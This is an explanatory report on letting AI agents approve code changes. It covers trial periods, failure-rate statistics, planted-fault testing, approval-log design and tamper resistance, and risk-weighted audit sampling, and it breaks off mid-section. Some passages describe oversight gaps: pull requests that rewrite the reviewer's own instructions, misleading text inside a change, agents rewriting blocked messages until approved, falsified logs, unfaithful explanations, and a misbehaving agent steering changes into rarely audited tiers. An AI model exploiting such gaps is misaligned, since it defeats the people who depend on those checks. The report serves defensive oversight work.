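On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot, its AI assistant, approve pull requests. The feature is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Administrators can turn it on for an organisation or a single repository, and limit it to certain file paths. Enterprise administrators can keep it off in all their organisations or let each one decide. Once the feature is enabled, Copilot's approval counts toward the required number as a colleague's would, and any new commit cancels it.

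A pull request can change the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. Teams can put review guidance in repository files, and GitHub says that Copilot reads those files from the branch with the proposed changes so that people can try new instructions before merging them. A team that allows Copilot to approve should keep those files out of the paths Copilot can approve. Cursor's agent avoids the problem by using the version of its approval policy from before the change. If it can't determine that version, it leaves the decision to a person.

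Anthropic changed its position on approval by agents during 2026. When it launched Code Review in March, it wrote that the tool "won't approve PRs — that's still a human call". On 23 November (the date given in CIOL's *Anthropic's Claude Ship Takes On The Work*), it announced Claude Ship, a set of three agents. Code Review looks for problems. PR Steward, in beta, repairs failing checks and responds to comments, but can't approve or merge. Claude Approvals, also in beta, approves PRs.

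Claude Approvals follows a policy that the team writes in plain language. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* explains that the agent becomes active once a connected repository has a policy file on its default branch, the main version of the code. The policy can use Code Review findings or classifiers that the team describes in ordinary language, and it can require a person for particular kinds of change. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with the right policy and GitHub set to merge automatically, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it. Anthropic warns customers that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

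In a modest example from Anthropic, a customer had misunderstood a documentation page, and a product manager asked Claude Tag, another of the company's agents, whether a fix was underway. Claude Tag opened a pull request to correct the page. Code Review found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals approved the change, and it merged that evening.

Agents can do very different amounts of work before approving a change. Copilot's review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub, whereas Anthropic's Code Review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25. A team that trusts one approving agent after a long trial has therefore learned little about another.

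### The trial period

In shadow mode, an approving agent runs on real changes and records what it would have decided, but cannot approve them. cubic has three settings for this, Disabled, Shadow and Live. Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in what it calls observe-only mode. Clinton says all new AI reviewers at Anthropic begin in shadow mode, posting comments for people to approve until they have earned trust. The company had already done something similar with security reviews of project designs. Claude assessed the risks first, and once the security team trusted its assessments, teams could approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch low-risk.

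The obvious test is to compare the agent's verdicts with those of people who review the same changes. This works best if the reviewers decide before they see the agent's verdict, because a busy reviewer who sees "ready to approve" may just go along with it, and the test would count that as agreement. cubic's shadow mode posts its verdict in a comment on the pull request, where reviewers can see it before they decide. Copilot does the same, even for teams that haven't let it approve anything.

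Even honest agreement between an agent and human reviewers can be very weak evidence that the agent judges changes well. If reviewers approve 95% of changes and an agent approves 95% at random, the two will agree about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The changes worth studying are the ones they disagree on, especially those the agent would have approved but a person sent back.

PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a system for deciding when an agent can approve code changes. PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting engineers to outages, sorts changes into fifty groups, based on ten kinds of work and five levels of impact. For each group it tracks a changeless approval rate, the share of the agent's pull requests that people approved without asking for revisions. A group can qualify for agent approval only after enough examples, and only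 while its rate stays above a threshold. Work without an explicit policy still goes to a person. The system wasn't yet making merge decisions when PagerDuty described it in July 2026.

PagerDuty points out that a change approved without revisions may have been excellent, or the reviewer may barely have looked at it. Careless review also raises the share of an agent's changes that are approved without revisions. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a fault that needs fixing. Reviewers who catch 30% of the faults will approve 97% of the changes without revisions, while reviewers who catch 90% will approve 91%. If the agent needed a rate of 95% to gain the authority to approve, it would gain it only with the careless reviewers, even though its work was the same.

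The people in the trial may also be unusual. PagerDuty says early adopters are more likely to believe in the system and forgive its mistakes. A high rate could mean that the agent's code contains fewer errors, or just that it is easier to read. PagerDuty also uses later fixes and production failures as evidence, though it doesn't consider any of these measures perfect either.

### What a clean record proves

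If an agent approves n changes and the true failure rate is p, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures have occurred, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

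Bates counts more than 500 AI-approved pull requests at Customer.io over three months without a production incident. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At the same pace, the company would merge about 2,000 such changes a year, and up to 12 of them could cause incidents. The true number may well be zero, but 500 approvals are too few to establish that.

| Approvals | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
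|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The bound is reliable only if every failure has been counted, and a permission flaw that nobody has exploited yet would not appear in Customer.io's record. The calculation also treats all the approvals as similarly risky. If 480 of the 500 had been wording changes and only 20 had touched customer data, the bound for changes to customer data would be 14%.

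PagerDuty's fifty groups deal with the second problem, but they leave less evidence in each group. If an agent's 3,000 pull requests were spread evenly, each group would have 60, and even a perfect record in one group would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%. The riskiest groups would probably have fewer than 60. A team might wait years for enough evidence about database changes, and by then it would be using a different model.

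### Inserting faults on purpose

Because dangerous changes are rare, a team can test the agent with planted faults. The team takes a working change, removes a permission check or introduces some other defect, and sees whether the agent would approve it. The planted change must have no way to reach production. Clinton says Anthropic's security team attacks its own AI reviewers this way, by trying to insert malicious changes.

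Small tests also give imprecise estimates of an agent's catch rate. An agent that catches 36 of 40 planted faults scores 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval for its true catch rate runs from roughly 77% to 96%. Narrowing that range to about three points either side of 90% would take nearly 400 faults. Estimates for a single type of fault are even less precise because they rest on fewer examples. If ten of the 40 faults were missing permission checks and the agent caught all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of such faults in general.

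A team could mix the same faults into its human reviewers' normal work to measure the share of defects they catch, which is missing from the studies of human review. If the reviewers caught 12 of the 40, their range would be about 18% to 45%, well below the agent's. Forty faults would then be enough to show that the agent catches more than those reviewers, but not to choose between two good agents.

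The results also depend heavily on which faults the team plants. Crude faults make the agent look better than it is, and engineers tend to plant mistakes they already know about. Past incidents are a better source, because those defects got through real reviews. paddo reports that the Claude Code team turns each of its past incidents into a test case for its AI reviewer. A team that also adjusts the reviewer's instructions until it passes such cases needs to keep some out of that tuning. Otherwise, the test will measure how well the reviewer handles bugs it was tuned to find. Text inside a change can also mislead the reviewing agent, so the planted set should include malicious changes as well as honest mistakes.

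### How accurate the reviewers are, and whether they share blind spots

Published figures on AI reviewers cover false alarms more fully than missed bugs. Anthropic's Code Review reported findings on 84% of pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those under 50 lines. It caught one small change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it on their own. The closest figure to a catch rate is Clinton's estimate that Anthropic's automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and missed the rest. Those bugs were probably harder to catch than most, since each had already got past whatever checks existed at the time. Anthropic published all of these figures about its own reviewers.

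The main objection to this approach is that the same model usually writes and reviews the code. Claude writes about 80% of the code that merges at Anthropic and does much of the reviewing. If it misunderstands how a payment service behaves after a timeout, it may write a bug and then approve it for the same reason. paddo argues that taking a vote among reviewers doesn't help, since five copies of Claude have the same blind spots.

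Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. If they miss the same faults, the pair still misses 10%. Real pairs fall between these two rates. A team can estimate a pair's rate by giving both reviewers the same planted faults and counting the ones that neither catches.

paddo, whose own process has Claude review a change before a model from another company does, looked through five weeks of logs for evidence. In 51 cases a second model had reviewed a change after Claude, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug. The bugs included a refund counted twice after a timeout, and a file path that let one user read another's files. Claude checked the second model's findings and rejected about one in four as wrong.

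The log is weaker evidence than "29 out of 51" makes it seem. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews were of a single large pull request. Some of the bugs were introduced in commits made after Claude's review, and Claude had been running at medium effort. paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". The log also doesn't include a second review by Claude for comparison. Any extra review of a big, messy refund system would probably find something, so we can't tell from the log how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the code again.

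paddo's coding tests are better evidence of shared blind spots, although they concern writing code rather than reviewing it. On one task, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in all four runs, and so did its successor. Repeating a model often repeats its mistake. Switching models isn't a complete answer either, since one task defeated every model that paddo tried.

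Clinton's reply to this kind of worry is that Anthropic uses many narrow reviewers, each with its own focus and context, and that they "do not share biases and blindspots". That claim is too strong if they all run on Claude. An agent that looks only for permission errors may well find one that a general reviewer overlooked in a long diff, so narrow scopes help with divided attention, but not with gaps in the model's knowledge or mistakes it makes consistently. Anthropic also runs conventional static-analysis tools, which are a more convincing independent check because they look for known patterns of error without using a language model. A second company's model is a cheap addition for code where a mistake would be serious, provided that something filters out its false alarms.

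### When to take the authority away

A serious incident in a change that the agent approved is the clearest reason to suspend its authority to approve. One failure in 500 approvals only raises the upper bound on the agent's failure rate from 0.6% to 0.95%, which wouldn't justify much by itself, but the cause of the failure is more informative than the count. If the agent approved a data leak because it never looks at what an object contains, it could miss the same fault in any similar change, and people should review those changes until the agent passes tests for that fault.

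A model upgrade should suspend the authority even if nothing has gone wrong, because the clean record was the old model's. Anthropic's incident-response agent contacted a colleague with more power only after an upgrade, even though nobody had given it new permissions. At a minimum, the new model should return to shadow mode and be tested on the planted faults again. According to paddo, the Claude Code team keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on the test cases. On a small test, that rule can keep changes that are no better, since a rise from 36 to 38 faults caught out of 40 could easily be chance. It also helps to compare which faults were caught before and after the change, because the total can rise despite a new failure on the permission checks.

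Sometimes the model changes without a deliberate upgrade. Cloudflare's configuration includes chains of backup models and lets its engineers switch each reviewer's model remotely. This keeps reviews running during an outage, but any model that might approve a change needs to have passed the trial.

A rising revert rate takes longer to reveal a problem. The Claude Code team uses reverts and incidents as checks while it tries to reduce the time people spend on review, reasoning that a rise in either would mean it had only postponed the human work. This suits a team with a great many merges. A firm with Customer.io's volume has about 170 agent approvals a month, and if 1% are normally reverted, it should expect one or two reverts. Four would look like a doubling, but chance alone would produce four or more in about one month in eleven. The firm would need several months to confirm that its agent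 had become worse, so it shouldn't wait for the revert rate to rise before acting on a single bad approval.

PagerDuty wants engineering leaders, not the system, to decide when to withdraw an agent's autonomy, for example because of poor results or temporarily before a major launch. It keeps the permission in a policy outside the agent, so withdrawing it means changing a rule. Leaders are well placed to make lasting decisions, but there is a good case for letting the system suspend approvals immediately and having a person decide whether to restore them. A mistaken suspension causes some delay and extra reviews, whereas a flawed agent at a busy company could approve hundreds of changes before leaders met. The suspension should be narrow where possible, because sending every change back to people at once would encourage them to skim.

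Once a group of changes starts merging without human approval, the changeless approval rate for that group gets no new data, which leaves less evidence for deciding whether to withdraw the agent's authority. PagerDuty plans to have people audit a sample of the merged changes. It also suggests periodically returning a whole group to full human review to see whether the agent's work still holds up.

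## What an approval log records

People mostly need an approval record months after the merge, when an agent-approved change has caused a problem and someone asks why that exact version could merge without a person reading it. By then the firm may have replaced the model and rewritten its tier rules, and the engineer who requested the change may have left.

### The fields

An approval log should identify the exact version of the code by its commit hash, a string computed from the code and its history, so that any edit produces a different hash. The log needs both the hash the agent approved and the hash that merged, because merging often creates a new commit. To show whether a person was involved, it also needs the identities of the author and the approver, and whether each was a person or an agent. If an agent wrote the change, the log should also name the person who asked for the work.

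To show that the rules allowed a merge, the record needs the change's risk tier, the rule that assigned it, and the versions of the policy and the model that applied the policy. It also needs the check results, the review findings and how each was resolved, and the agent's stated reasons. The time of approval shows whether the approval came before or after a policy change. The record also shows whether the firm selected the change for audit.

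AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends logging much less for every oversight decision: the reviewer's identity, the rationale and a timestamp. Those three fields show who approved a change, but usually not whether the approval followed the rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a record lacks any field a rule depends on, compliance with that rule is "undecidable", however many other events the log contains. If a firm's policy requires a clean security scan before an agent can approve, a log without scan results can't show that any approval was valid.

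The log should include refusals too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log held only the final email, it would look like a routine message. Code approved after three refusals of nearly the same version also deserves more suspicion than code approved on the first attempt, because each extra review is another chance to miss a flaw.

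Exceptions should be recorded in the same log as approvals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) defines an audit trail as a ledger that links technical history with approvals, waivers and attestations (formal statements that something is true). If a manager lets one change skip a failing check, an investigator should find that waiver beside the approval.

### An invented entry

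Suppose a support engineer at the firm with the billing service asks a coding agent to show invoice dates in each customer's time zone. An approving agent accepts the change, and the entry below appears in the log. All details in the entry are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version approved | Commit 7c1e40 in the web-app repository |
| Version merged | Commit e90b12 on the main branch, containing the same changes |
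| Author | Coding agent 14, session 8812 |
| Requested by | Dana Whitlock, support engineer |
| Approver | Approving agent 2, using its own account |
| Model and instructions | Model version of 12 August, review prompt 9 |
| Tier and rule | Low, under rule 4: "date and number formats on customer pages" |
| Policy | Version 31, with a hash of its text |
| Checks | Build, 412 tests, linter and security scan, all passed on 7c1e40 |
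| Findings | One: "The late-fee job also calls this function." The author agent closed it as incorrect and changed no code |
| Earlier refusals | None |
| Stated reasons | "This only changes how dates look on the invoice page." |
| Time | Approved 3 September at 14:02 UTC, merged at 14:09 |
| Drawn for audit | No |

Five months later, a customer in Chicago complains that the firm has been charging late fees a day early. An engineer traces the fault to this change and opens its log entry. The merged commit contains the same changes as the approved one, so nobody added code after the approval. Under version 31 of the policy, rule 4 covered formats on customer pages, but the change edited a function that other parts of the program share, so its risk tier was too low. The author agent was also wrong to dismiss the reviewer's finding.

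If the entry had held only a name, a rationale and a timestamp, the engineer would have learned just that approving agent 2 had described the change as affecting how dates look. With the fuller entry, the firm can fix this bug and also search the log for other approvals in which an author agent closed a finding without changing any code, have people check those changes, and stop accepting such closures.

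The closure field is easy to leave empty because people often resolve a comment with a click. Since August 2026, GitHub has let people give a reason when they resolve a comment from Copilot's code review (GitHub, 2026).

### What companies and platforms keep

Clinton says that Anthropic sends every automated approval, tool call and message between agents to its SIEM (security information and event management system), along with the signals the agent used. A SIEM collects events from across a company so that its security team can search them and set alerts. Logging messages is useful because a log of approvals alone would have contained nothing about the incident-response agent's request to another agent unless the fix had reached an approver.

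Clinton's team treats these agents as a new type of insider threat and raises alerts when they act "out of alignment". An insider threat is normally an employee or contractor who misuses access the company gave them. An approving agent also has valid credentials, so a system that only looks for break-ins won't detect its misbehaviour, and the security team has to look for unusual behaviour instead. Clinton gives no examples of the alerts, but reasonable ones would be for an agent approving far more changes than usual, reading files unrelated to the change, or messaging the author before approving it.

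According to Stark, Ona's approving agent posts a structured comment on the pull request explaining its reasoning on each of the six criteria, and Ona keeps the comment with the identity of the engineer who merged the change and the time. A label marks each pull request that the agent sent to a person. The comments are easy to read, and a small team can count the labels without building anything. This record is less useful for investigating thousands of changes, because software can't reliably search free text for a particular kind of closed finding. People with enough access to a repository can usually edit its comments and labels.

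GitHub's audit log adds a record of agent activity that the agents don't write themselves. *Audit log events for agents* lists four key fields: the action, a marker that the actor is an agent, the ID of the agent's session and the person who initiated the event. *Audit log events for your organization* also lists the ID and permissions of the access token (the credential a program uses). None of these fields covers the tier, the policy or the findings, so a firm has to add those itself.

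The view of agent events also reaches back only 180 days, so a firm that wants to investigate older changes has to export the log. A preview feature streams the full text of requests to Copilot and its responses, but cuts off any text that would take a record over 1 MB and marks the record as truncated. An agent's work also can't always be traced back to a person. When a bot opens a pull request and the review starts automatically, GitHub has no licensed account to attribute the review to and can bill the organisation instead. In that case, the firm should record who set the bot to work.

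Signed provenance standards address whether an outsider can trust the record. One such standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), is for showing how software was produced. Its *Source* track, which covers source code, has four levels. At the second, the code host must produce tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change, when, and under which controls. It must produce this evidence at the time of the change, so nobody can invent a convincing history later.

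SLSA publishes its summaries in the format of in-toto, a standard for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies a commit by its hash and records a claim about it, for example that a named verifier checked the commit against a policy at a certain time and it passed. A firm could attach its approval record to the commit in the same way. SLSA lists code reviews and test results as possible subjects for such statements but doesn't specify their format, so the firm still has to choose the fields.

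SLSA also requires evidence that a control stayed on. If an administrator switches off a required check, merges a change and switches the check back on, the firm can claim continuous enforcement only from the next protected version. Individual approval records would not show this, since a change merged while the check was off may have no record.

The highest SLSA level requires two trusted persons to agree to each change, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval can't count as one of the two. SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. But its examples, Dependabot (which updates third-party packages) and bots that copy code between repositories, do far more predictable work than an agent that judges code. An approving agent wouldn't qualify if one engineer could rewrite its instructions.

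### Signals and stated reasons

The signals in an approval record are inputs to the decision that somebody else can check, such as a test result, a list of changed files or a scanner's warning. An investigator can run the same tests on the same commit and see whether they pass. The reasoning in the record is text the model wrote to explain its decision, but the decision may have had another cause.

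Some signals also come from models, such as a classifier's tier or a confidence score. These are harder to check because the firm may no longer have the model, or the model may give a different output when rerun. The log should therefore store the classifier's input as well as its output.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they combined. Models' explanations often don't meet this standard. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint.

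The experiments closest to code approval had models judge other people's work. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. The verdict shift rate measures how much a model's choices changed with the swap. GPT-4o's rate was 30% on factual answers, and Claude 3 Haiku's was 71% on creative writing, yet neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations for those tasks. Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations of factual answers, but its rate was still 32%, so the irrelevant labels influenced its choices even though it often mentioned them.

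These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and choosing between two stories leaves more room for irrelevant influences than checking whether a function tests a user's permissions. But pull requests contain many similar cues, such as a senior engineer's name or a title that describes the change as trivial. An approving agent could be swayed by one of them and still explain its decision only in terms of the code. A firm can test for this by showing the agent the same diff under different names and titles and counting how often the decision changes.

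Written reasoning is sometimes a useful guide to how an agent reached a decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. So an agent's working notes from tracing a permission check through five files are probably better evidence than two sentences attached to the approval of a new button label, which the model could have approved without reasoning.

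The order in which the model writes its evidence and its verdict also matters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a procedure for models that compare summaries. The model first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages as evidence. The notes are then locked, and the model scores the summaries from the notes alone before ranking them. On a set of 1,000 summaries, this procedure made the models' rankings and explanations markedly less sensitive to misleading labels. Vercel's classifier already has to quote lines of code before it picks a tier. If the software also saved those quotations before the model gave its verdict, an investigator would know that the model hadn't chosen the quotations to fit the verdict.

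Even an unfaithful explanation can be useful, because it often contains claims that somebody can check. In the invented entry, the agent wrote that the change only affected the invoice page. Searching the code for other uses of the function would have shown within seconds that this was false. So an investigator should use stated reasons as leads and rely on signals to decide whether the approval followed the rules.

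### How approval logs fail

Shared accounts make it impossible to tell who approved a change. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a teaching case in which a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's own log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Similarly, if a firm's reviewer, package updater and release scripts all work through one service account, an approval from that account doesn't show which of them gave it. Clinton's advice to give each agent a single-purpose identity prevents this problem, and session and token IDs narrow down the source of an approval further.

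A log can also fail to show that one agent passed work to another. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the log shows agent B calling an outside service but omits that agent A gave it the task. Each record should therefore include the ID of the request that started the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' trails coherent.

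An approval can also apply to an older commit than the one that merged. SLSA's two-person review rule requires approval of the final version, and another review before code approved for one branch moves to a different one. GitHub enforces the first requirement for Copilot's approvals by cancelling them when new commits arrive. A firm should still run a regular job that compares approved and merged versions, in case someone has bypassed the setting. The job must compare the changes themselves, since the two hashes will often differ for harmless reasons. It must also ignore Copilot's "ready to approve" assessments, which GitHub doesn't count toward merge requirements.

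Nobody can judge an old approval without knowing which version of the policy applied. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim such as "our agent only approves low-risk changes" unless it specifies the policy and version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. A version number is little help if someone can edit the policy without changing the number. The sample statement in SLSA's specification identifies its policy only by a web address, and the text at that address could also change. The firm should store hashes of the policy and the agent's prompt in each record, and keep a copy of every version of both.

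The most serious failure is a log that the approving agent can edit or fill with false entries. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels:

- There is no protection, and anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- The log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the chain.
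- Entries carry digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

All of these protect entries after they are written, but they don't prevent software from writing false ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also found that SWE-agent, another coding agent, leaves gaps in its log without any tampering. It rejects certain replies from its model and records neither the reply nor the rejection, which left tool calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs.

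Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record that the agent's software doesn't write. They logged everything that passed between that software and the model, then checked each record against the other. In one set of runs, with rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of the 84 unaltered ones.

The hosting platform is the natural second writer for merged code, because a merge can't happen without it. The firm can compare the platform's list of merges with its own approval records every day. If a merge has neither a human approval nor an agent's record, an entry is missing or someone bypassed the rules. An entry for a merge that isn't on the platform's list is wrong. The approving agent must not be able to write to the platform's log or approve changes to the code that compares the records. *Notarized Agents* (2026) goes further by having each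 service an agent uses sign a receipt with a key that the agent never holds.

Better records needn't add much delay. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A second writer can confirm which version the agent approved and when, but not that the stated reasons were the real ones.

A complete and accurate log is of little use if nobody looks at it. At thousands of merges a day, people can't read every entry, and they aren't good at spotting false ones. Dai and colleagues had three people read each record and took the majority verdict, which identified 37% of altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered ones. Software should therefore do the checks that have a definite answer, such as whether the merged code matches the approved code, whether the model version has passed its trial, and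 whether an author closed a finding on its own change. Each failed check should alert a named person. People should spend their reading time on entries that need judgement, including those the firm samples for audit. A firm can test whether anyone responds to the alerts by planting an entry, such as an approval by a model version it has never allowed, and timing how long someone takes to ask about it.

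## Choosing which agent-approved changes people audit

A firm that has people audit a sample of agent-approved changes wants to find harmful changes while it can still undo them, and to estimate how often the agent is wrong so that it knows whether to keep trusting it. To find harmful changes, auditors should read the changes most likely to contain serious defects. To estimate the error rate, they also have to read plenty of ordinary changes, because most of what agents approve is ordinary, and even a low error rate there can produce more defects than all the risky code combined.

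Suppose agents approve 10,000 changes in a week, of which 9,000 are low-risk, 900 are moderate and 100 are sensitive. The firm has time to audit 300 changes. At $60 per review, as in the earlier example, those audits would cost $18,000, while reviewing all 10,000 changes would cost $600,000.

### Uniform, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a uniform sample, every change has the same chance of selection, here 3%. The firm would read about 270 low-risk changes, 27 moderate ones and 3 sensitive ones. The sample's defect rate directly estimates the rate for the whole week's changes, but the audit covers very little of the sensitive code. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) says the common policy of reviewing 10% at random is better than no rule but blunt, because it inspects the same fraction of everything regardless of risk or track record.

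A stratified sample is a separate random draw from each tier, with the number of audits in each tier fixed in advance. In a uniform draw, those numbers depend on chance, and a draw of 300 would contain no sensitive changes in about one week in twenty.

Risk-weighted sampling gives a change a higher chance of selection if a defect in it would do more harm. The simplest method is to stratify by tier and sample each tier at a different rate. In the example, auditors read 90 low-risk changes (1%), 135 moderate ones (15%) and 75 sensitive ones (75%). A firm with a risk score for every change could instead use the score to set each change's probability of selection. Either way, every approved change needs some chance of selection, because the sample provides no evidence about changes that could never be in it.

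Financial auditors have worked this way for decades. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard, defines audit sampling as testing fewer than all the items in an account balance or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard, has an appendix on stratification and value-weighted selection. The best-known value-weighted method is monetary-unit sampling, which, according to Ciferi's guide to the standard, gives every euro the same chance of selection. An invoice for €50,000 is therefore 100 times as likely to be in the sample as one for €500.

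An invoice has an amount printed on it, but a person or a model has to estimate the risk of a code change. Monetary-unit sampling is known to be poor at finding understated amounts, because the understatement makes an item less likely to be picked. Similarly, if a classifier labels a sensitive change low-risk, the change's chance of an audit drops from 75% to 1%. Low-tier audits are still the main way to discover such mistakes, which is one reason to keep doing them even though most will find nothing.

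Auditors can also pick changes on a hunch, but they can't use those picks to estimate anything about the changes they didn't audit. The FRC, which sets auditing standards in the UK, counts sampling as statistical only if the selection is random and the auditor uses probability theory to evaluate the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes examining whether people understand the AI-written research they are responsible for, recommends combining random selection with auditors' own choices. Auditors could choose many cases by importance or warning signs and drop any of those after a first look, but they would have to complete every audit selected at random. Code auditors need that rule too, because skipping randomly selected changes that look uninteresting would make the sample unrepresentative.

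### From eight findings to an estimate

The auditors find one defect in the low tier, four in the moderate tier and three in the sensitive tier. Eight defects in 300 audits is 2.7%, but that isn't the agent's error rate, because the sample contains far more risky changes than the week's work did. To correct for this, the firm divides the number of defects found in each tier by the tier's sampling rate:

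| Tier | Approved | Audited | Sampling rate | Defects found | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Moderate | 900 | 135 | 15% | 4 | 27 |
| Sensitive | 100 | 75 | 75% | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 8 | 131 |

The estimate is about 131 defects, or 1.3% of the week's approvals, half the raw figure. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which adds 1/π for each defect found, where π is the probability of sampling the change that contains it. A defect adds 1/π if auditors select its change and nothing if they don't, so its average contribution over many samples is π × 1/π = 1. The total is therefore right on average, whatever the sampling rates, as long as auditors recognize every defect in the changes they review.

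The raw share of audits that find a defect also varies for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the firm shifted 50 audits from the low tier to the moderate one, that share would probably rise, and a manager might conclude that the agent had become worse. The firm has to save each change's selection probability, because nobody can correct the figure later without it.

### How much rests on one finding

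Of the 131 estimated defects, 100 come from the single defect found in the low tier. The estimate would have been 31 if the auditors had not sampled that change, and 231 if they had found a second defect in that tier. Differences this large are normal with a 1% sample. Even if the low tier contained exactly 100 defects every week, the sample would include none of them in about 37% of weeks and two or more in about 26%.

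The standard error measures this kind of luck. If N is the number of changes in a tier, n the number audited and p the share of audited changes with a defect, the variance of the tier's estimated total is

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

This gives about 9,900 for the low tier, 148 for the moderate tier and 1 for the sensitive tier. The square root of their sum, about 100, is the standard error of the estimate of 131, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low tier. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would start below zero, which is impossible for a defect count. An exact binomial interval works better with so few findings. For one defect in 90 audits, it runs from 0.03% to 6%, or about 3 to 540 defects in the low tier.

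So the firm knows a lot about its sensitive changes, where it has found three defects and probably missed about one. It knows very little about its other changes. It should report the tiers separately instead of leading with 1.3%. It should also grade defects by severity, since the total counts a wrong date format and a data leak as one defect each.

Combining several weeks of audits makes the estimates more precise. If the agent and the rules stay the same for 13 weeks, the firm will have audited 1,170 low-tier changes and found perhaps 13 defects. The standard error for that tier would fall from about 100% of the estimate to about 28%. But a model upgrade during the quarter would mix the records of two agents.

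Dismissing the low-tier defect as a fluke would cut the estimate from 131 to 31, which will tempt a busy team. The FRC defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the population, so anyone who wants to exclude the defect has to prove it is unrepresentative. In a 1% sample, a hundred similar errors would produce only one sampled error on average, so finding a single error doesn't show that it is a one-off.

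### The chance of noticing a problem

If auditors read each change with probability r, the chance that they miss one particular defective change is 1 − r. The chance that they miss all of k such changes is (1 − r)^k. So the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^k

| Sampling rate | 1 defect | 10 defects | 100 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 15% | 15% | 80% | over 99.9% |
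| 75% | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the agent has a blind spot that puts ten defects into the low tier each week. At a 1% rate, the auditors have about a 10% chance of seeing one in a given week. After seven weeks, the chance would reach about 50%, and about 70 of these defects would have merged. To have a 90% chance of seeing one in the first week, the auditors would have to read about 21% of the low tier. That is roughly 1,850 changes, or six times the whole audit budget.

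*Comprehension Audits* calculates how many audits a firm needs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. It needs 9 audits if a quarter of all cases would fail, 22 if a tenth would and 45 if a twentieth would. The same formula gives 230 audits for a failure rate of 1% and about 2,300 for 0.1%. A modest sample therefore exposes an agent that often makes the same mistake, but offers very little protection against a rare disaster. A firm worried about rare disasters needs a control that covers every change.

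The formula assumes that the changes it covers all have the same chance of being audited. An attacker or misbehaving agent that could steer its changes into the low tier would face the 1% audit rate every time.

### Dividing 300 audits between the tiers

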